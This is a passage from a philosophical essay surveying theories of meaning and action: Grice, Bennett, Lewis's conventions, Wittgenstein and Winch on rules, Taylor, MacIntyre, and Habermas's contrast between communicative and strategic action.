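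An Open University course suggests a different reply. Grice could require the speaker's intention to match what the speaker believes the sentence means in the community. The soldier does not believe that the line is about officers, so he does not meet the requirement. Meaning still depends on the speaker's state of mind, but the account of what a speaker means now mentions what a sentence means. This threatens to make the theory circular, because Grice's followers wanted to explain sentence meaning by speaker meaning. They could avoid the circle by applying the requirement only where a convention already exists, provided that speakers can also mean things where there is no convention.

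They could also accept that the soldier means that he is a German officer while his words mean something else. This seems less strange if we remember the bidder who misheard the auctioneer and offered a price he did not mean.

Searle also cited Wittgenstein's challenge to say "It's cold here" and mean "It's warm here". Nobody can do this at will, but intentions may explain why. According to Bennett, a person cannot intend an action to achieve something if he believes it has no appreciable chance of doing so. An English speaker who says "It's cold here" to another English speaker does not normally expect her to take him to be saying that it is warm, so he cannot intend this. Conventions therefore limit what speakers can mean by limiting what they can expect others to understand.

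Searle's other objection was that speakers sometimes do not care whether anyone believes them. A witness, for example, may testify knowing that the jury has made up its mind. Bennett suggested that such a speaker may intend only that the hearer think of what he is saying, and realise that he intends this. Bennett also did not need Grice's clauses to cover every case, since he claimed only that satisfying them is sufficient for meaning something and left open whether it is necessary.

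Strawson's paper had already suggested a distinction between speech acts that depend on the speaker's intention and those that also depend on conventions beyond the meaning of the words. If someone tells a skater that the ice over there is very thin, he may be warning her. Conventions give his words their meaning, but his remark needs no further convention to be a warning. It is enough that he intends her to take it as one. By contrast, a spectator who shouts "Out!" at a cricket match cannot give the batsman out, whatever he intends, because the rules give that power to the umpire. The auction bid is more like the umpire's decision than the warning.

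### From speakers to sentences

*Paul Grice*, the British Academy's memoir of the philosopher, describes the second stage of his project as explaining what a sentence means in English through what speakers mean on particular occasions, and records that he met difficulties at both stages. His first attempt at this explanation, in 1957, was that a sign means roughly what people in general intend to bring about by using it.

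Bennett explains why a general habit is not enough for a sentence to have a meaning in a language. If most English speakers happened to mean the same thing by a noise, that could be a coincidence, and someone who used it differently would be unusual but not wrong. But someone who uses a sentence to mean something other than what it means in the language is usually making a mistake. Meaning therefore requires a regularity that people keep to for the right kind of reason, but they can't have established it by agreement, because they would have needed a language to agree.

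The American philosopher David Lewis supplied such a regularity in *Convention* (1969). He started with situations where people want to coordinate, such as the broken-off telephone call. If the original caller has always rung back before, and both people know this and know that the other knows it, each has a good reason to do the same again. A convention, on Lewis's account, is a regularity that a group maintains for this reason. It needs no agreement. Lewis's account also answers Weber's worry that expectations about other people's expectations would be unstable, because such expectations can be stable when people have a precedent and their interests coincide.

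Lewis applied this to signals. His best-known example comes from the American Revolution, when a sexton in a Boston church hung out lanterns to tell Paul Revere how the British were coming. A simplified version has two states of affairs, the British coming by land or by sea. The sexton can see them and has two signals, one lantern or two. Revere can see only the lanterns and has two acts, warning of an attack by land or by sea. Each man scores 1 if the warning is correct and 0 if not. The table gives the sexton's score first.

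| | Revere warns of land at one lantern, sea at two | Revere warns of sea at one lantern, land at two |
|---|---|---|
| **Sexton hangs one lantern for land, two for sea** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Sexton hangs two lanterns for land, one for sea** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two of the four combinations work perfectly, and they are equally good because two lanterns are no more suitable for signalling the sea than the land. Once the men are using one system, neither can change it alone without making both worse off. The sexton could also hang one lantern regardless of what he saw. Revere would then learn nothing from it, and if the two routes were equally likely, he would be right half the time on average, whatever he did.

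Lewis's account of convention explains how a signal's meaning can be arbitrary and yet not up to the individual. The sexton may privately decide that two lanterns mean the redcoats are coming by land, but Revere will still warn people that they are coming by sea. Lewis also argued that by following such a convention, a person means something in Grice's sense, since he acts on expectations about what others will take him to be doing.

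The game is much simpler than a conversation because, as Bennett notes, Lewis's signals work only where speaker and hearer agree on one best thing for the hearer to do if the message is true. If I tell you that it rained in Lisbon yesterday, there may be nothing for you to do about it. For language in general, Lewis therefore turned to conventions that coordinate speakers with other speakers. Bennett thought that this left out the hearer. He imagined a community in which everyone speaks a private language that all the others understand. Its members would communicate well even though no two of them spoke alike. So he widened Lewis's account to cover the beliefs that hearers acquire as well as the actions they perform. Hearers do not choose their beliefs, but they form them for reasons, and a known precedent can be one.

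### Bennett's tribe

The players in Lewis's game already have beliefs, preferences and expectations about each other. Jonathan Bennett's *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976) tries to show how an observer could discover these in creatures without a language, and then watch meaning develop among them. It is the clearest attempt to show that purposive action can be interpreted before language is.

Bennett begins with goals. Restating part of his theory in *Cognitive ethology* (Bennett 1983), he asks when we may say that an animal aims to escape from leopards. Suppose that it always makes the same movement when it meets a certain smell, and that this usually gets it away from a leopard. The link between smell and movement explains everything, so talk of a purpose adds nothing. But if the animal also responds to other signs of leopards, and finds other ways to escape when the usual one would fail, these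 events may have nothing in common except that each is a way of escaping from a leopard. Mentioning the goal then explains something that no single mechanical rule does. Bennett admits that each of these events might still have its own mechanical explanation.

In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, Bennett (1978) insists that an observer can infer what an animal wants from its actions only by assuming something about what it thinks, and vice versa. Grice's clauses also require beliefs about other creatures' intentions, but Bennett argues that these involve no new principle. If beliefs are complicated dispositions to behave, then a creature that can try to make something flexible can in principle try to produce a belief, and a creature that can believe that something is fragile can in principle believe that another creature has an intention.

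That argument is too quick, because a creature might intend to produce something that is in fact a belief without thinking of it as a belief, just as Oedipus intended to strike a man who was in fact his father. Bennett's stronger point is that the creature's behaviour could reveal the difference. To find out whether an animal wants to frighten me or only wants me to run away, we can ask what it would have done if I had obviously been unable to run.

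The 1973 article describes the first time a member of its imaginary tribe means something. One tribesman acts out a man being struck on the head by a heavy object. Another sees this and steps out from under a palm tree just before a coconut falls. Someone studying the tribe already knows a good deal about what its members want and notice. The performance has no practical use, such as felling a tree or catching a fish, so the second tribesman can tell that it is for his benefit. Its form suggests something about a blow to the head, and the only thing about such a blow worth telling him just then is that he is about to receive one. He knows from experience that the performer tends to help him find out the truth, so he believes the warning and moves. If this is the best explanation of their behaviour, the performer has met Grice's conditions without relying on any convention.

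Next time the performance can be less detailed, because the hearer remembers the first one. Eventually it need not resemble a blow, since both tribesmen know what it has meant before and rely on that. Bennett thought it plausible that conventions of meaning developed this way, although his argument did not depend on it.

An observer who arrives later, when the signal no longer resembles a blow, has two ways to learn what it means. She can watch what the hearer does after hearing it, which often shows what he has come to believe. She can also consider what he needed to know. If she can see a loose coconut above him and he can't, that is evidence about the message. The hearer can't normally use either clue in time, so he needs the convention. One case is seldom conclusive, but several can narrow the possibilities until only one meaning fits them all.

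Some philosophers object that creatures without a language can only act as if they had beliefs. Bennett replied that they could read "belief" in whatever weaker sense they would allow, and his argument would work unchanged. Perhaps it would, but the tribe would then have meaning in a correspondingly weaker sense, and we would still have to ask whether that amounts to the meaning English speakers have.

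Bennett's tribe is also imaginary. He showed how behaviour could support such an interpretation if creatures behaved in these ways. In 1983 he thought that researchers had found little convincing evidence of real beliefs and intentions in animals, and he suspected that we could credit animals with thoughts about thoughts only by weakening the concepts. But his story only has to be coherent to count against the claim that purposes and messages are impossible without a shared language.

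### Schiffer's retreat

Schiffer's 1972 book contains the most ambitious version of the programme. According to Reiland's (2018) *Review of Gary Ostertag's (ed.) Meanings and Other Things*, Schiffer wanted to explain linguistic meaning in terms of what speakers mean, and to explain what speakers mean in terms of their intentions. He hoped it would then be possible to explain intentions and other propositional attitudes without using any notion of content. In *Remnants of Meaning* (1987), he argued against the programme.

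Schiffer had come to doubt several of the programme's assumptions. It treats believing as a relation between a person and the content that a "that" clause stands for, but he thought no account of these contents worked. He also gave up hope of reducing beliefs and intentions to physical or functional states. Finally, he denied that a natural language has a systematic theory that derives each sentence's meaning from the meanings of its words.

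The first two doubts concern beliefs and intentions in general, and someone could share both and still explain speaker's meaning by intentions. The third is a more direct problem for explaining sentence meaning this way. Two lanterns are a complete message with a history of use, but most long English sentences have never been used before, so there is no precedent for what people mean by them. A Gricean must therefore extend conventions from whole messages to words and ways of combining them. Bennett's article deliberately left word meaning aside. Even someone who thinks, against Schiffer, that English has such a systematic theory must still explain how speakers' intentions give the words their meanings.

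Schiffer kept a role for communicative intentions. In 2020 he and Stephen Neale published a chapter on expressions such as "she" and "that", whose reference changes with the occasion. According to Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Schiffer and Neale hold that an intention to refer to a particular thing with such an expression is a kind of Gricean communicative intention. This claim is much narrower than the one Schiffer gave up. It would explain how a speaker refers to a particular woman by saying "she", but not why the English word "she" can be used that way.

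Even the smaller claim has opponents. Devitt (2020), in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, denies both that intentions to refer determine reference and that communicative intentions constitute what a speaker means. Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who points at a hospital room and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He has Mary in mind, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives the medication to Jane and can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. If the doctor's intention alone determined what he said, she would have disobeyed him. The natural response is to distinguish what he meant, which concerned Mary, from what he said, which concerned Jane.

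Grice's account of speaker's meaning can survive this separation. It still explains how a person can warn someone with a mime, and what a speaker means beyond his words when he mentions ice as a warning. Later work has relied mainly on this part of the theory. Researchers use it in "rational speech act" models to calculate how a hearer should interpret an utterance, and some critics of chatbots use it to argue that a chatbot's output means nothing.

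The auction bid fits the account, but the account is incomplete because it takes for granted the offer to buy that the bidder intends the auctioneer to recognise. Lewis can explain why a raised arm rather than a nod became the signal for a bid, but that does not explain how anyone could intend to bid before there were auctions.

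## Wittgenstein and Winch: purposes depend on shared rules

By Wittgenstein's reasoning, nobody could have intended to bid before there were auctions. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, he imagines someone who thinks a whole sentence must have been in his mind before he said it, since he intended it from the start, and replies that this is a misleading picture of intending. An intention is "embedded in a setting, in human customs and institutions". His own example is chess, which nobody could intend to play if the technique of the game did not exist. Similarly, a speaker can intend the construction of an English sentence in advance only because he can speak English.

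Wittgenstein argues that a person can intend to play chess only if the game exists. A man without a chessboard can intend to play when he gets home, even if the plan would fail, but if there were no such game, nothing in his mind could be the intention to play it. Chess is defined by all its rules, and nobody who wants to play runs through them all in his head. Yet he can know which game he meant without waiting to see what he does. Wittgenstein finds the connection between the wish to play and the rules in the list of rules, in the teaching of the game, and in the everyday practice of playing it.

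Wittgenstein also states the opposite view, that two people could begin a game of chess in a world without any other games and then be interrupted. He asks how the rules would be present in their minds. A little earlier, he had admitted that if two members of a tribe without games sat at a chessboard and made the moves, we would say they were playing chess. But he then imagines them yelling and stamping in a way that we could translate, by suitable rules, into the same game, and he doubts that we would still call it a game. We already know chess, so we may describe the pair at the chessboard as playing it because of our own practice more than anything in their minds.

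Morelli (2024) notes in *Wittgenstein on Habit and Custom* that the German word for "custom" in the chess remark, *Gepflogenheit*, also appears in Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. But much later in *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein gives a cat stalking a bird as an example of the natural expression of an intention, and cats have no institution of stalking. He also observes that we say a dog is afraid his master will beat him, but not that he is afraid his master will beat him tomorrow. The simplest way to reconcile these remarks is to say that some intentions need a custom or a language and others do not, but Winch made a stronger claim.

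### Winch's argument

In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), Peter Winch argued that all meaningful behaviour, and therefore all specifically human behaviour, follows rules. He began with Weber's notion of sense and argued in four steps:

1. An action that has a sense commits the agent to something further.
2. An action can commit the agent only if it applies a rule.
3. There is a rule only where someone could make a mistake and other people could point it out.
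4. So an action has a sense only in relation to a social context.

Winch took his example of a commitment from Weber. A reader who puts a slip of paper between the pages of a book is using a bookmark only if he means the slip to mark where he will start reading again. He may never open the book again, but that would need an explanation, such as that he forgot or got tired of the book.

Winch thought that this commitment has the same form as the link between defining a word and using it later. If I define a word today, I can misuse it tomorrow, so something must make that later use a mistake. Wittgenstein had pointed out that interpreting the rule again can't settle this, because I can make anything I do agree with a rule if I interpret it suitably. In his example, I have learned to react to a signpost in a particular way, and I follow it only insofar as there is a regular use of signposts.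 He adds that thinking I am following a rule is different from following it. Winch concluded that if nobody else could point out my mistake, nothing would count as a mistake, and I would have no rule.

Winch held that people can follow rules without being able to state them, as long as there is a right and a wrong way of doing what they do. He also allowed that a person can have a private rule of conduct, but only if that person has some experience of a society with rules and others could in principle understand the rule and judge whether the person was following it.

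Winch's example of voting adds a requirement about what the agent knows. A man whom Winch calls N votes Labour because he thinks that a Labour government will preserve industrial peace. Another man votes Labour only because his father always did, and he has no reason to offer, but he too has cast a vote. For either of them to vote, there must be a parliament and a government that depends on it in a certain way, and the voter must have some familiarity with them. Winch imagines foreign administrators who get people with no idea of elections to mark slips and drop them into boxes. He denies that these people are voting, even if the slips decide who governs. Pettit (2000), in *Winch's Double-Edged Idea*, takes the argument to be that agents can find a reason for their actions, or a sense in them, only by conceptualising them under rules.

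### Statistics and pieces of metal

Weber wanted an interpretation both to make sense and to fit what people usually do. Winch objected that statistics may suggest that an interpretation is wrong but cannot settle the question, because the remedy for a failed interpretation is a better one. An anthropologist who takes a tribe's magical rites for primitive science might predict exactly when they will take place and still misunderstand them. Winch compared him to someone who knows how probable each word is in Chinese but might not even realise that it is a language.

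This seems right about identifying a practice, but Weber also wanted statistics to check claims about the people who take part in it. Someone who knows what voting is may still wrongly believe that most Labour voters care about industrial peace, and he will not discover the mistake by analysing the concept of a vote.

Winch's other criticism was that Weber sometimes forgot his own idea of sense. Weber had described wages as pieces of metal that workers receive, hand to other people in return for objects, and get back from people in helmets when someone takes them away. Winch denied that such a description still describes paying, buying and policing. A man who hands another a coin may be repaying a debt, making a gift or settling a bet, and no record of where the metal went can show which. For Winch, the relations between these people exist only through ideas such as money and property. He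 allowed that an outsider's description can help us notice what is too familiar to see. Weber could have accepted the criticism without changing his definition of action.

### Taylor: practices are more than attitudes

Weber explained the state through the beliefs that officials and citizens have about it. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that such beliefs are not enough. In his example from *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), two parties bargain over a contract. To do this, they must see themselves as separate parties with their own interests, who can make offers, refuse them and break off the talks. In the traditional Japanese village, as Taylor describes it, people valued unanimous decisions so highly that forming two opposing sides would itself have been a breakdown. The villagers could disagree and reach a decision, but they could not bargain in this sense.

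Taylor concluded that the language of offers and refusals helps to constitute bargaining, which would not be what it is if its participants did not make these distinctions. He called such meanings "intersubjective". People can share them without holding the same opinions. For example, a union and an employer can disagree about every term of a contract and still both know what it is to make an offer. A researcher who asked each of them about their attitudes and added up the answers would have a record of their disagreement, but she would already need to understand bargaining to know what it was about.

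Taylor's argument doesn't require a collective mind, since bargaining would no longer exist if everyone forgot how to do it. But the argument does make it hard to explain bargaining by individual beliefs, because the relevant beliefs are about offers, and we cannot say what an offer is without describing the practice of bargaining.

An individualist might reply with Lewis's lantern example, in which the sexton and Paul Revere could sustain a convention without having the concept of one. Perhaps someone could explain bargaining in terms of simpler expectations in the same way. Taylor did not prove that this is impossible, but bargaining is a much harder case than a signal with two lanterns.

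### MacIntyre: reasons that make a difference

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre criticized the human sciences for decades, as Blakely recounts in *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle*. In 1967, however, MacIntyre published a reply to Winch, who had treated explaining an action by reasons as different in kind from explaining it by causes.

MacIntyre gives the example of a hypnotist who tells a man to leave the room after waking. The man leaves and, when asked why, sincerely says that he needed fresh air. This is ordinarily a good reason to leave a room, but it does not explain why he left if he would have left anyway. So when we explain an action by a reason, we claim that having the reason made a difference to what the agent did. MacIntyre took this to be a causal claim.

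The same problem can arise without a hypnotist. Suppose that N votes Labour, wants industrial peace, and comes from a family that has always voted Labour. We can identify what he did from the rules of elections, and both motives make sense of it. To know which motive moved him, we have to know whether he would still have voted Labour if he had expected a Labour government to bring strikes. Evidence about how he and others like him vote in different circumstances bears directly on this. Winch partly conceded the point in a 1990 preface, where he agreed that people properly speak of motives as causes and said that he had used the word "cause" too narrowly.

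MacIntyre also objected that agents can misdescribe what they are doing, so a social scientist cannot simply adopt their account. Winch's book partly allows for this. He imagines that N forgets to post a letter to a colleague who was promoted over N's head, and that a Freudian attributes this to unconscious resentment of the promotion. Winch thinks the explanation can be right even if N denies it, but only if N understands what it is for someone to be promoted over his head. Similarly, he allows economists to use the term "liquidity preference" even if business people don't know it, as long as the economists understand what business people mean by money, cost and risk.

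Hammersley's *Is there any such thing as social science evidence?* quotes a sharper version of the point from a 2008 book by Hutchinson and colleagues, who defend Winch. They deny that social scientists may overrule the criteria used by people who practise child rearing, surgery or politics. Even if they are right about the criteria, the people who use them can still be wrong. A surgeon may describe an operation incorrectly by surgeons' own standards, and a bidder who says he is making an investment may really be trying to beat his brother.

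### From some intentions to all

Chess, voting and bidding are strong evidence that some intentions depend on institutions. But the dependence holds for intentions under particular descriptions. Without auctions or any form of property, the man in the third row could not intend to bid for the clock, but he could still intend to get hold of it, much as a dog may try to get hold of a bone.

Winch's general argument was supposed to cover simple purposes too, but it relies on two different senses of commitment. In the weaker sense, someone is committed to doing something if their not doing it would need explaining. A reader who marks his place in a book is committed in this sense to going back to it. But so is a cat that creeps up on a bird, since we wonder whether it heard something or lost interest if it then walks away, and the cat isn't following a rule. In the stronger sense, breaking a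 commitment means doing something wrong by the rules, as a bidder does when he refuses to pay. The reader who gives up on his book has not done anything wrong, so it is unclear that his bookmark committed him in this sense.

Winch's point about correction has a similar gap. Imagine a castaway who has lived alone since infancy and cuts notches in trees to mark the way to water. If he follows a notch the wrong way, he goes thirsty, and he needs nobody to tell him that something has gone wrong. Winch could answer that the castaway's thirst shows only that he has not found water, not that he misread the notch, since we still have to say what made the notch mean "left". This is a serious difficulty for signs, but an action can fail without involving any signs, as when a cat misjudges its leap.

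Even for signs, the argument shows at most that other people must be able to grasp the rule, and a visitor to the island might work out what the notches are for. It does not follow that the castaway must have known a society with rules, as Winch requires. Wittgenstein himself imagined people who speak only in monologue and thought that an explorer might be able to translate their language.

Actions that seem to have no rules, such as going for a walk, are also a difficulty. It is hard to say what the wrong way to go for a walk would be. Winch admitted in 1990 that he had gone too far in claiming that all meaningful behaviour is governed by rules, and that distinguishing between kinds of rule was not enough to fix this. Pettit finds Winch's claims about understanding individuals persuasive, but thinks only some of his claims about societies are sound and none are well established. Pettit's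 favourable judgement about individuals fits the voter much better than someone going for a walk.

Where an intention does need an institution, we can still ask how the institution began. Wittgenstein remarks that, as things are, he could invent a game that nobody ever plays, and asks whether someone could have done this if mankind had never played any games. But auctions could have begun without anyone intending to bid. People may first have held out what they would give for a fish while the seller waited for something better. Once this had happened often enough to become a custom, their children could intend to bid. No one in this story has an intention that requires a practice that does not yet exist.

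Wittgenstein's remark about chess rules out explaining the first auction by an earlier intention to bid, but Lewis and Bennett can still start from simpler purposes. Offering goods in exchange for a fish already requires some understanding between buyer and seller, so an intentionalist would have to start with something simpler still, perhaps getting food or warning a companion. Whether that explanation succeeds depends partly on what creatures without a language can intend, which arguments about voters cannot settle.

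## Habermas: reaching understanding is not a kind of purposive action

Habermas, who died in March 2026, thought that communication could not be built out of purposes, however simple. Renn's obituary, *Jürgen Habermas* (2026), summarises Habermas's main work, *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), as the claim that people realise reason in their uncoerced efforts to understand each other, not in isolation.

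Habermas's central term is *Verständigung*, or reaching understanding, in which two people come to agree, through speech, about something in the world. He contrasts it with purposive action, which is intervening in the world to bring about a chosen end by suitable means. He makes this contrast in two essays, first published in 1981 and 1988 and collected in *On the Pragmatics of Communication* (Habermas, 1998).

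Habermas learned a good deal from Wittgenstein. According to the translator's introduction to Habermas's *On the Pragmatics of Social Interaction* (2001), he agreed that nobody can follow a rule unless someone else could in principle check whether they are following it correctly. But Habermas thought Wittgenstein tied meaning too closely to the customs of particular groups. People who share a custom can still ask whether it is right, and they expect each other to answer with reasons.

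### The charge against Weber

Habermas thought Weber's mistake began with his definition of action. Weber explained the sense of an action by the beliefs and intentions of a single agent, and only then added other people, as something the agent takes into account. On this view, agreement in language derives from purposive agents influencing one another. As evidence, Habermas quotes a passage where Weber describes a language community as many individual acts, each performed in the expectation that others will understand what the agent means.

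The passage is weaker evidence than it looks, because Weber says in it that he is describing a limiting case in which everyone acts with purposive rationality. But he did leave consensus unexplained, so it was reasonable for Habermas to ask whether Weber's starting point could explain it.

Habermas found two ways of classifying action in Weber. The "official" one is the list of four types. Following the sociologist Wolfgang Schluchter, Habermas distinguishes these types by how much the agent considers. The dealer at the auction considers means, ends, values and consequences. The parishioner ignores consequences. The man with the smirking rival ignores values as well, and the old collector considers only means.

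An observer can use this classification to judge how well one person plans. He can criticise the dealer for choosing ineffective means or having false beliefs about the market, but he cannot use it to judge whether the dealer treats anyone fairly. Habermas points out that it also accounts poorly for moral conduct, because it includes someone who acts on a conviction whatever happens but leaves out someone who considers the consequences as a matter of principle.

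The "unofficial" classification distinguishes social relations by what holds them together. People may adjust to each other because their interests happen to fit or because they agree on a norm, and in either case they may do so more or less rationally. Habermas arranges the possibilities roughly as follows.

| What coordinates people's actions | Less rational | More rational |
|---|---|---|
| **Interests** | Customs that people keep up out of habit | Strategic action, such as competition in a modern market |
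| **Agreement on norms** | Conventional action that follows a tradition | Action under norms that people could justify to each other, as in a modern legal system |

Two rivals bidding for a clock adjust to each other's interests. The winner and the auctioneer have a different relation, because both recognise a rule that the winner must pay. Habermas complained that Weber saw this difference but did not work out its implications, and that Weber modelled rational agreement on private contracts.

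Weber could accept the table and still say that recognising a rule consists in having certain beliefs and expectations. Habermas turned to speech to show that agreement is more than that.

### Knowing that someone means something

According to Habermas, Grice and his successors repeated Weber's mistake by trying to explain meaning by a speaker's intention to affect a hearer. He argued that knowing a speaker's purpose in saying something is different from knowing what she means.

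If a stranger on a railway platform grabs your sleeve and speaks urgently in a language you don't know, you can recognise that she intends to tell you something without understanding what it is. She might be telling you that the train is cancelled or that your coat is on fire.

A Gricean would say that you have recognised only part of her intention. She also intends you to believe something in particular, such as that your coat is on fire, and if you recognised this intention you would know what she meant. Habermas's argument therefore does not refute the analysis, but it does show how heavily the analysis depends on the hearer recognising the speaker's intention. Hearers usually find out which belief a speaker wants them to have by understanding her words, so they cannot usually find out what her words mean by first discovering the intention.

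Bennett's tribesman made himself understood with a mime, but with the coconut loose, there was only one thing worth telling his hearer. Habermas regards such cases as fallbacks that people use when they cannot speak directly, and he accuses intentionalists of treating the fallback as the original form of communication. Bennett could reply that miming is a fallback for us because we have a language, but was not one for the tribe, which had none.

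Habermas conceded that intentionalists start from fewer assumptions, and that if they succeeded they would explain the shared linguistic rules that he takes for granted. In his own view, a sign belongs to a common stock that allows two people to understand the same matter in the same way, and is not a tool with which one person gets another to recognise an idea.

### The running friend and the order to drop a gun

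In the 1988 essay, Habermas compares two scenes. In one, he sees a friend running past on the other side of the road. He can tell she is running, and presumably that she wants to get somewhere quickly. But she may be trying to catch a train, be late for a lecture, believe someone is following her, or have panicked for some other reason. An onlooker can guess her plan from the circumstances but can be certain of it only if he can share her point of view.

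In the other scene, his girlfriend tells him to drop his gun. He then knows fairly well that she has given him an order. Habermas concludes that speech acts "interpret themselves". Austin had pointed out that we do things by saying things, and Habermas adds that in doing so we also say what we are doing. Only someone who speaks the language and takes the position of the person addressed can benefit from this self-interpretation.

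The comparison is not quite fair. The onlooker knows that his friend is running as surely as the man with the gun knows that he has received an order. The onlooker does not know why she is running, and the man cannot tell from the order alone why his girlfriend gave it. She may be afraid that the gun will go off, or want to save whoever it is pointing at, or want the man defenceless. Habermas himself had made almost the same point in 1981. He wrote that a hearer who understands a request cannot tell what else the speaker hopes to achieve by it, just as an observer cannot tell why an acquaintance is hurrying along the street.

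The two cases still differ, because the friend would be running even if she did her best to hide it, while the girlfriend gives an order partly by making it known that she is giving one. But Grice's analysis also captures this difference, since he holds that a speaker intends her audience to recognise what she intends.

Lies, irony and acting are a further difficulty. A man who says "Wonderful weather" in a downpour is not praising the weather, and an actor who shouts "Drop the gun!" in a rehearsal is not giving an order. A liar can say "I am telling you the truth" just as an honest person can. Habermas limits his claim to "standard conditions", under which a speaker means literally what she says, but her words cannot guarantee that conditions are standard. The hearer has to judge this from the situation and what he knows of the speaker, just as the onlooker has to judge the runner.

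Habermas replied that deceptive uses of language are parasitic on honest ones. A lie works only if the hearer assumes that the speaker is sincere, so not all speech could be deceptive. This is plausible, but a hearer cannot use it to tell whether a speaker is lying.

Speech still makes a large practical difference. If the running friend shouts across the road that she is about to miss her train, she rules out most of the possibilities the onlooker was considering. He has to believe her, but he no longer has to guess why she is running.

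### Three ways to refuse a glass of water

The psychologist Karl Bühler held that a linguistic sign represents a state of affairs, expresses something about the speaker, and appeals to the hearer, all at the same time. Habermas thought that each of the main theories of meaning was built on one of these functions. Grice's school started from what the speaker means, formal semantics from the conditions under which a sentence is true, and the later Wittgenstein from the use of words in shared activities.

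Habermas tried to combine them by saying that a speaker makes three "validity claims", which a hearer can accept or reject. She claims that what she says or presupposes is true, that it is right for her to say it in the circumstances, and that she is being truthful about what she thinks, feels or wants. His earlier work also included a claim to be intelligible, according to the introduction to *On the Pragmatics of Social Interaction*, but he had dropped it by 1981.

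His example is a professor who says to a student in a seminar, "Please bring me a glass of water." The student can refuse on any of three grounds:

- The professor has no right to treat him like an employee.
- She does not really want the water and is trying to make him look foolish in front of the others.
- The nearest tap is so far away that he could not get back before the seminar ends.

The student challenges the rightness of the request in his first reply, the professor's truthfulness in his second, and the truth of something she takes for granted in his third. Habermas claimed that a hearer can challenge any speech act that aims at understanding in these three ways, and that anyone who rejects an intelligible speech act challenges it in at least one of them.

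The last part of this seems too strong. The student can admit that the professor was entitled to ask, that she is thirsty, and that the tap is just outside the door, and still say that he would rather not go, because a request, unlike an order, leaves people free to decline. *El pragmatismo trascendental y dialógico de Jürgen Habermas* (2012) raises a similar, more general doubt, agreeing with the philosopher Pere Fabra that the communicative use of language can hardly account for the aims of every speech act.

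Habermas used validity claims to explain what it is to understand an utterance. The British philosopher Michael Dummett had argued that we understand a statement if we know what would entitle someone to assert it. Habermas extended this to all speech acts, arguing that we understand one if we know what kinds of reasons would make it acceptable. For example, when a flight attendant tells a passenger to stop smoking, he must know two things to understand her: that he would have to put out his cigarette, and what could justify her directive, such as a safety regulation.

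By giving the directive, the attendant also offers a kind of guarantee that she could justify it if the passenger challenged her. Habermas thinks this guarantee gives her words their power to coordinate what people do. The passenger puts out his cigarette because he accepts that she could give a good reason, even if he never asks for one. Guarantees of truthfulness differ because argument cannot prove that a speaker is sincere, though his conduct can cast doubt on it. If someone confesses that he finds your behaviour loathsome but invites you to dinner every week, you have reason to doubt that he meant it.

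Habermas does not require the hearer to think that the reasons are good. A passenger who suspects that the attendant has invented the regulation still understands her. This makes his account of understanding more plausible, but weakens the link between understanding and agreement. When Searle's witness testifies to a jury that has already made up its mind, he claims that his testimony is true, and the jurors know what would support it, even if he is not trying to persuade them.

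### Why agreement is not a product

Suppose a woman tells a friend that she has given notice at her firm. Habermas says she achieves her illocutionary aim if the friend understands her and accepts what she says as true. If the news frightens him, that is a perlocutionary effect, and in other circumstances the same news might relieve him.

Habermas thus makes the hearer's acceptance part of the aim of a speech act. This choice matters, because one can warn a skater that the ice is thin even if the skater does not believe it. By 1988, Habermas was distinguishing a speaker's success in being understood from her success in having what she says accepted. His case against treating speech as purposive action depends mainly on acceptance, and he argued it on three grounds.

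Habermas began with the relation between ends and means. A cook can describe the meal she wants without saying how she will make it, and then choose any method that will produce it. But we cannot describe the aim of reaching understanding independently of language, because we have to explain the two together.

The same is true of many aims that have nothing to do with agreement. A chess player cannot describe checkmate without mentioning the rules and pieces of chess, yet he moves his queen to bring it about. If Habermas is right about language, he has shown that speaking resembles other activities with rules, but he has not yet shown that reaching understanding differs from purposive action.

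His second reason is that a speaker cannot cause a hearer to agree. One person can fell a tree alone, but speaker and hearer have to reach agreement together, because the hearer must accept the claim freely and for reasons. If the speaker gets the hearer to say yes by threats, bribes or deception, neither of them can regard the result as an agreement.

This is the most persuasive of the three, but people can have purposes that depend on someone else's free decision. A man who proposes marriage wants his girlfriend to say yes because she wants to marry him. He may choose the restaurant and rehearse his speech to bring this about, and he fails if she accepts out of fear. His purpose limits the means he can use, but he is still acting to achieve it.

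Maria Ulkan defends a position of this kind in *Intention – Bedeutung – Kommunikation* (1997), which she edited with Gerhard Preyer and Alexander Ulfig. Following the German philosopher Georg Meggle, she holds that communicative action is instrumental action, and that illocutionary intentions are a special sort of perlocutionary intention. Grice had made this position easier to defend by requiring that the hearer respond for a reason, so that analysing speech as purposive action does not mean treating the hearer as an inanimate object.

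Finally, Habermas appeals to how things look to the people talking. People who act purposively meet each other as objects or opponents in the world. A speaker and hearer address each other as "you" and share a "lifeworld", his term for the language and unquestioned knowledge in the background of their conversation. To them, he says, the agreement they seek is not another state of affairs in the world for one of them to produce.

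That may describe the attitude of people absorbed in a conversation, but they can also step back from it. A diplomat may spend the morning planning how to reach an agreement and then reach it that afternoon, without changing her mind about what she wants.

Habermas allowed that we can describe all actions, including speech acts, as goal-directed if we speak generally enough, but he denied that a speaker could intend agreement as an effect to be caused by whatever means work. This narrower claim seems true, since someone who would be just as happy to hypnotise her opponent as to convince him does not want his agreement. It does not follow, though, that we can explain agreement without mentioning what speakers intend.

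### Communicative and strategic action

Habermas calls an action instrumental if the agent follows technical rules to change something in the world, as when he saws a plank. An action is strategic if the agent tries to influence another rational agent's decisions for the sake of his own success. People act communicatively when they coordinate their plans by reaching understanding, and pursue their own goals only if they can agree about their situation.

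People who act communicatively still have goals. In his 1988 essay, Habermas treats purposive activity and reaching understanding as two elementary types of action, neither reducible to the other, and says that both are present whenever people use language to deal with each other. Suppose two neighbours agree to take turns driving their children to school. Each has the ordinary purposes of getting a child to school and saving some petrol, but reaching the agreement that fits their plans together is not purposive in Habermas's sense. Communicative action combines the two elements, with agreement coordinating the participants' plans.

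A bank robber who points a gun at a cashier and shouts "Hands up!" is acting strategically. The cashier obeys because of the gun, without asking whether he is entitled to give orders. Habermas says that the robber makes a claim to power in place of a claim to validity.

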